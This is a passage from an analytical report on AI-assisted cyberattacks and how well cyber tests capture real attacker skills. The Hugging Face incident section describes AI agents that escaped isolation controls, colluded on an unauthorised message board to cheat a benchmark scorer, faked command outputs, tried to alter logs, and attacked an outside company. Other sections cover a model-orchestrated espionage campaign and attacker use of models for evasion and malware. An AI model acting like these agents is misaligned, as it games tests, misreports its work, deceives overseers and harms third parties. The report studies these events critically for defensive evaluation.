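Sceptics, including the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic also named no victims and did not explain how it arrived at 80 to 90%. The day after publication, it corrected the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it advises security teams to use AI for defence and sells a model that can do this.

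These objections apply most to the scale of the campaign and the model's independence. The details that make the model look less impressive, such as the invented results and the human approvals, are easier to believe because Anthropic had little reason to make them up. They also matter most here. Even by Anthropic's own account, people chose the targets and did much of the campaign planning.

The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools and focused its own development on connecting them to the model. This setup resembles Incalmo, the software that let models with modest CTF scores take over most of a set of emulated networks. In both cases, the surrounding software did much of what the model couldn't have done alone.

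### What attackers ask models for

GTG-1002 is one unusual case. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched a year of activity by 832 banned Anthropic accounts to MITRE's catalogue.

| Kind of help | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, of any kind | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
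| Weakening defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines | 6.5% |

Attackers evidently want help with hiding, which CTFs hardly score, but most of that help seems to go into preparing tools before an attack. Making a file harder to recognise is a programming task, quite different from passing for an employee for three months. The figures also measure what people asked for, not whether it worked. Models that succeeded on only about half of Irregular's evasion challenges could still receive many requests for evasion.

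Few accounts used a model inside a network they had broken into. The balance shifted a little during the year, as help with developing tools became less common and help with finding accounts on a compromised system and with automated data theft became more common. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise.

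Anthropic's risk score adds up the threat an attacker poses, the model's contribution, and the real or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used a model to move between machines averaged 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring gives such activities a high weight, which weakens the higher average as evidence of greater risk.

GTG-1002 is a more informative comparison. It had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, meaning that the group had the model carry out many stages in sequence and decide what to do next. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for orchestration or for a model that selects targets by itself, so checking a set of tests against the catalogue would miss both.

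Google's evidence from 2025 is similar. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that attackers used AI mainly in the early stages, for reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Some malware queried a language model while running, to avoid detection. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", because most still came from human and systemic failures. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers were mostly using its models to speed up methods they already had.

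Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware work involved techniques that are rare in known malware. This support isn't fully independent, because Anthropic gave Verizon data from its own study of banned accounts. These figures would reassure a developer worried mainly about novel attacks, but they cover a period before the strongest models of 2026.

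### How ordinary intrusions begin

Mandiant and Verizon also publish yearly figures on break-ins of every kind, with or without AI. Both sell security services and benefit when customers worry about attacks. Agreement between their figures is more interesting because their samples differ. Mandiant counts only the cases it investigated, while Verizon pools more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms.

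In both sets, exploiting a flaw was the most common way in, at 32% for Mandiant and 31% for Verizon. Mandiant's next most common were voice phishing, in which attackers deceive people over the phone (11%), and access left over from an earlier break-in (10%). Verizon's were phishing (16%) and the abuse of stolen or weak credentials (13%). About two thirds of the intrusions in each set started without an exploit.

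Many of the exploited flaws were already public. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, and took a median of 43 days to do so. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploits became the most common way in before the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, and their rise reflects slow patching. Reproducing known vulnerabilities is therefore closer to how attackers usually break in than a professional CTF is, even though it looks easier.

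Zero-days still matter. Kutscher puts the mean time of first exploitation at an estimated seven days before the patch's release. A few zero-days that attackers used for months could shift this mean a lot, so it doesn't show that most exploited flaws were zero-days.

### How long intruders stay

The median dwell time Mandiant reported, the time between a break-in and its discovery, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. For espionage it was 122 days, about 190 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range. Dwell time averaged 393 days in intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor that attackers install on network equipment. Most companies keep logs for about 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM they often couldn't tell how the attackers had got in.

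Ransomware gangs need much less patience. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attackers. The gangs also divide up the work. In 30% of ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often by another group. The median time for one group to hand access to the next fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

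Given this division of labour, a model good only at stealth or at keeping access could be useful to attackers who have plenty of ways into target systems, and no current test would flag it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

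The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, mainly to help each other cheat on ExploitGym, the benchmark that requires working exploits. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

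The agents coordinated by specialising and passing on work. One with a larger budget took over from another and directed much of the research into cheating. Some gave up their own runs to gather information for the others. ExploitGym scores each agent by whether it gets its own flag, so an agent that gave up its run to help the group would have failed.

A score for a single agent can also badly understate what a group can do. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into some system. Its best-of-12 score would be about 1%, which a developer might reasonably ignore. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds is

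1 − 0.999^1200 = 70%

On average, only about one of the agents would get in if they couldn't communicate, but when they can, any agent that hears about the success can follow. Something like this happened in July, when hundreds of agents were using one agent's method within hours.

*Deception.* More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what the agents' commands had returned. The agents also tried to alter logs of their actions, though the investigators saw no sign that they changed the records that counted. Most of this deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The false records the investigators saw were easy to spot. The episode is therefore good evidence that agents will try to hide what they are doing without being told to, but it gives little reason to think they do it well.

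Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked so that they could trick it. They mistakenly feared that it would reject flags they had obviously obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore used a great deal of skill to attack a company, partly because of an error. An experienced human attacker would probably have questioned whether the target was worth attacking, and no cyber test scores that judgment.

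OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the compromise from the investigation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13, but the investigators looked at almost nothing outside that week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out on the day of publication that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Part of this behaviour is now tested, but only because OpenAI based a test on the incident afterwards.

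### When exploitation was enough

No attack that AI is known to have carried out much of came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Evidence on whether causing such harm would require the untested skills therefore has to come from smaller attacks and from older ones carried out without AI.

| Kind of harm | Was an exploit enough? | What else decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A fast worm, such as WannaCry | Nearly | How many victims had installed the patch |
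| Ransomware in one company | No | Moving through the network and destroying backups |
| Long-term espionage | No | Choosing the right target and staying unnoticed |
| Agents attacking from inside their developer | Nearly | Coordination, and how soon somebody stopped them |

The tests' gaps matter least for ransomware. Gangs need to move through a network and disable the victim's means of recovery, skills that cyber ranges partly test, and they only have to stay unnoticed until they strike.

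Espionage depends most on the untested skills, but GTG-1002 shows that people can supply them instead of the model. Its operators chose the targets, and other teams seem to have taken over the long-term access. This favours the view that, for a group with experienced staff, a model's skill at exploitation is enough to make it hazardous. A beginner would need the model to supply the other skills too, and so far there is no well-documented case of a beginner using AI to run a long espionage campaign.

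### The attacks nobody counts

The absence of such a case proves less than it seems to, because every figure here comes from attacks that somebody discovered. Let s be the true share of intrusions that are stealthy, q the chance of discovering a stealthy one and r the chance of discovering an ordinary one. Then

share of known intrusions that are stealthy = s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × r)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 intrusions are stealthy and defenders discover 80% of the others, or 720.

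| Chance of discovering a stealthy intrusion | Stealthy cases counted | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2 | 0.3% |

The true share is 10% in every row. If AI made spies better at hiding, fewer espionage cases would be discovered, and a reader of the annual figures might think the threat was shrinking.

Dwell times have the same problem. If defenders find five intrusions after 5, 10, 14, 30 and 120 days, the median is 14 days. If five more are still undiscovered after a year, the median for all ten is over 240 days. Mandiant's percentages for how attackers got in also leave out cases where investigators couldn't establish the entry method, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Those cases probably include many of the longest intrusions, whose early logs are gone.

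Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, whether or not the victim notices anything, so it can catch attackers that Mandiant would miss. But it can't see anyone who uses another company's model or an open-weight one. The 832 accounts also include only those whose activity it could describe in enough detail, so careful attackers who reveal little of their purpose would be underrepresented.

Statisticians sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two independent searches. If a company's staff find 60 intrusions, outsiders find 40, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The two groups found 76 between them, so an estimated 24 escaped both. The method fails for the stealthiest attackers, because an intrusion that is hard for staff to find is usually hard for outsiders too. Another 50 intrusions that neither group could find would leave both lists,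 and therefore the estimate, unchanged. Mandiant's published figures don't allow even this calculation, since they record only who noticed each intrusion first.

Secret break-ins by hired testers avoid the problem, because the company that commissions them knows exactly how many there were. A testing firm could break into 50 companies, half of them with a model's help, and stay for three months. Comparing the share of break-ins that staff failed to notice in each half would directly measure how much the model helps with hiding.
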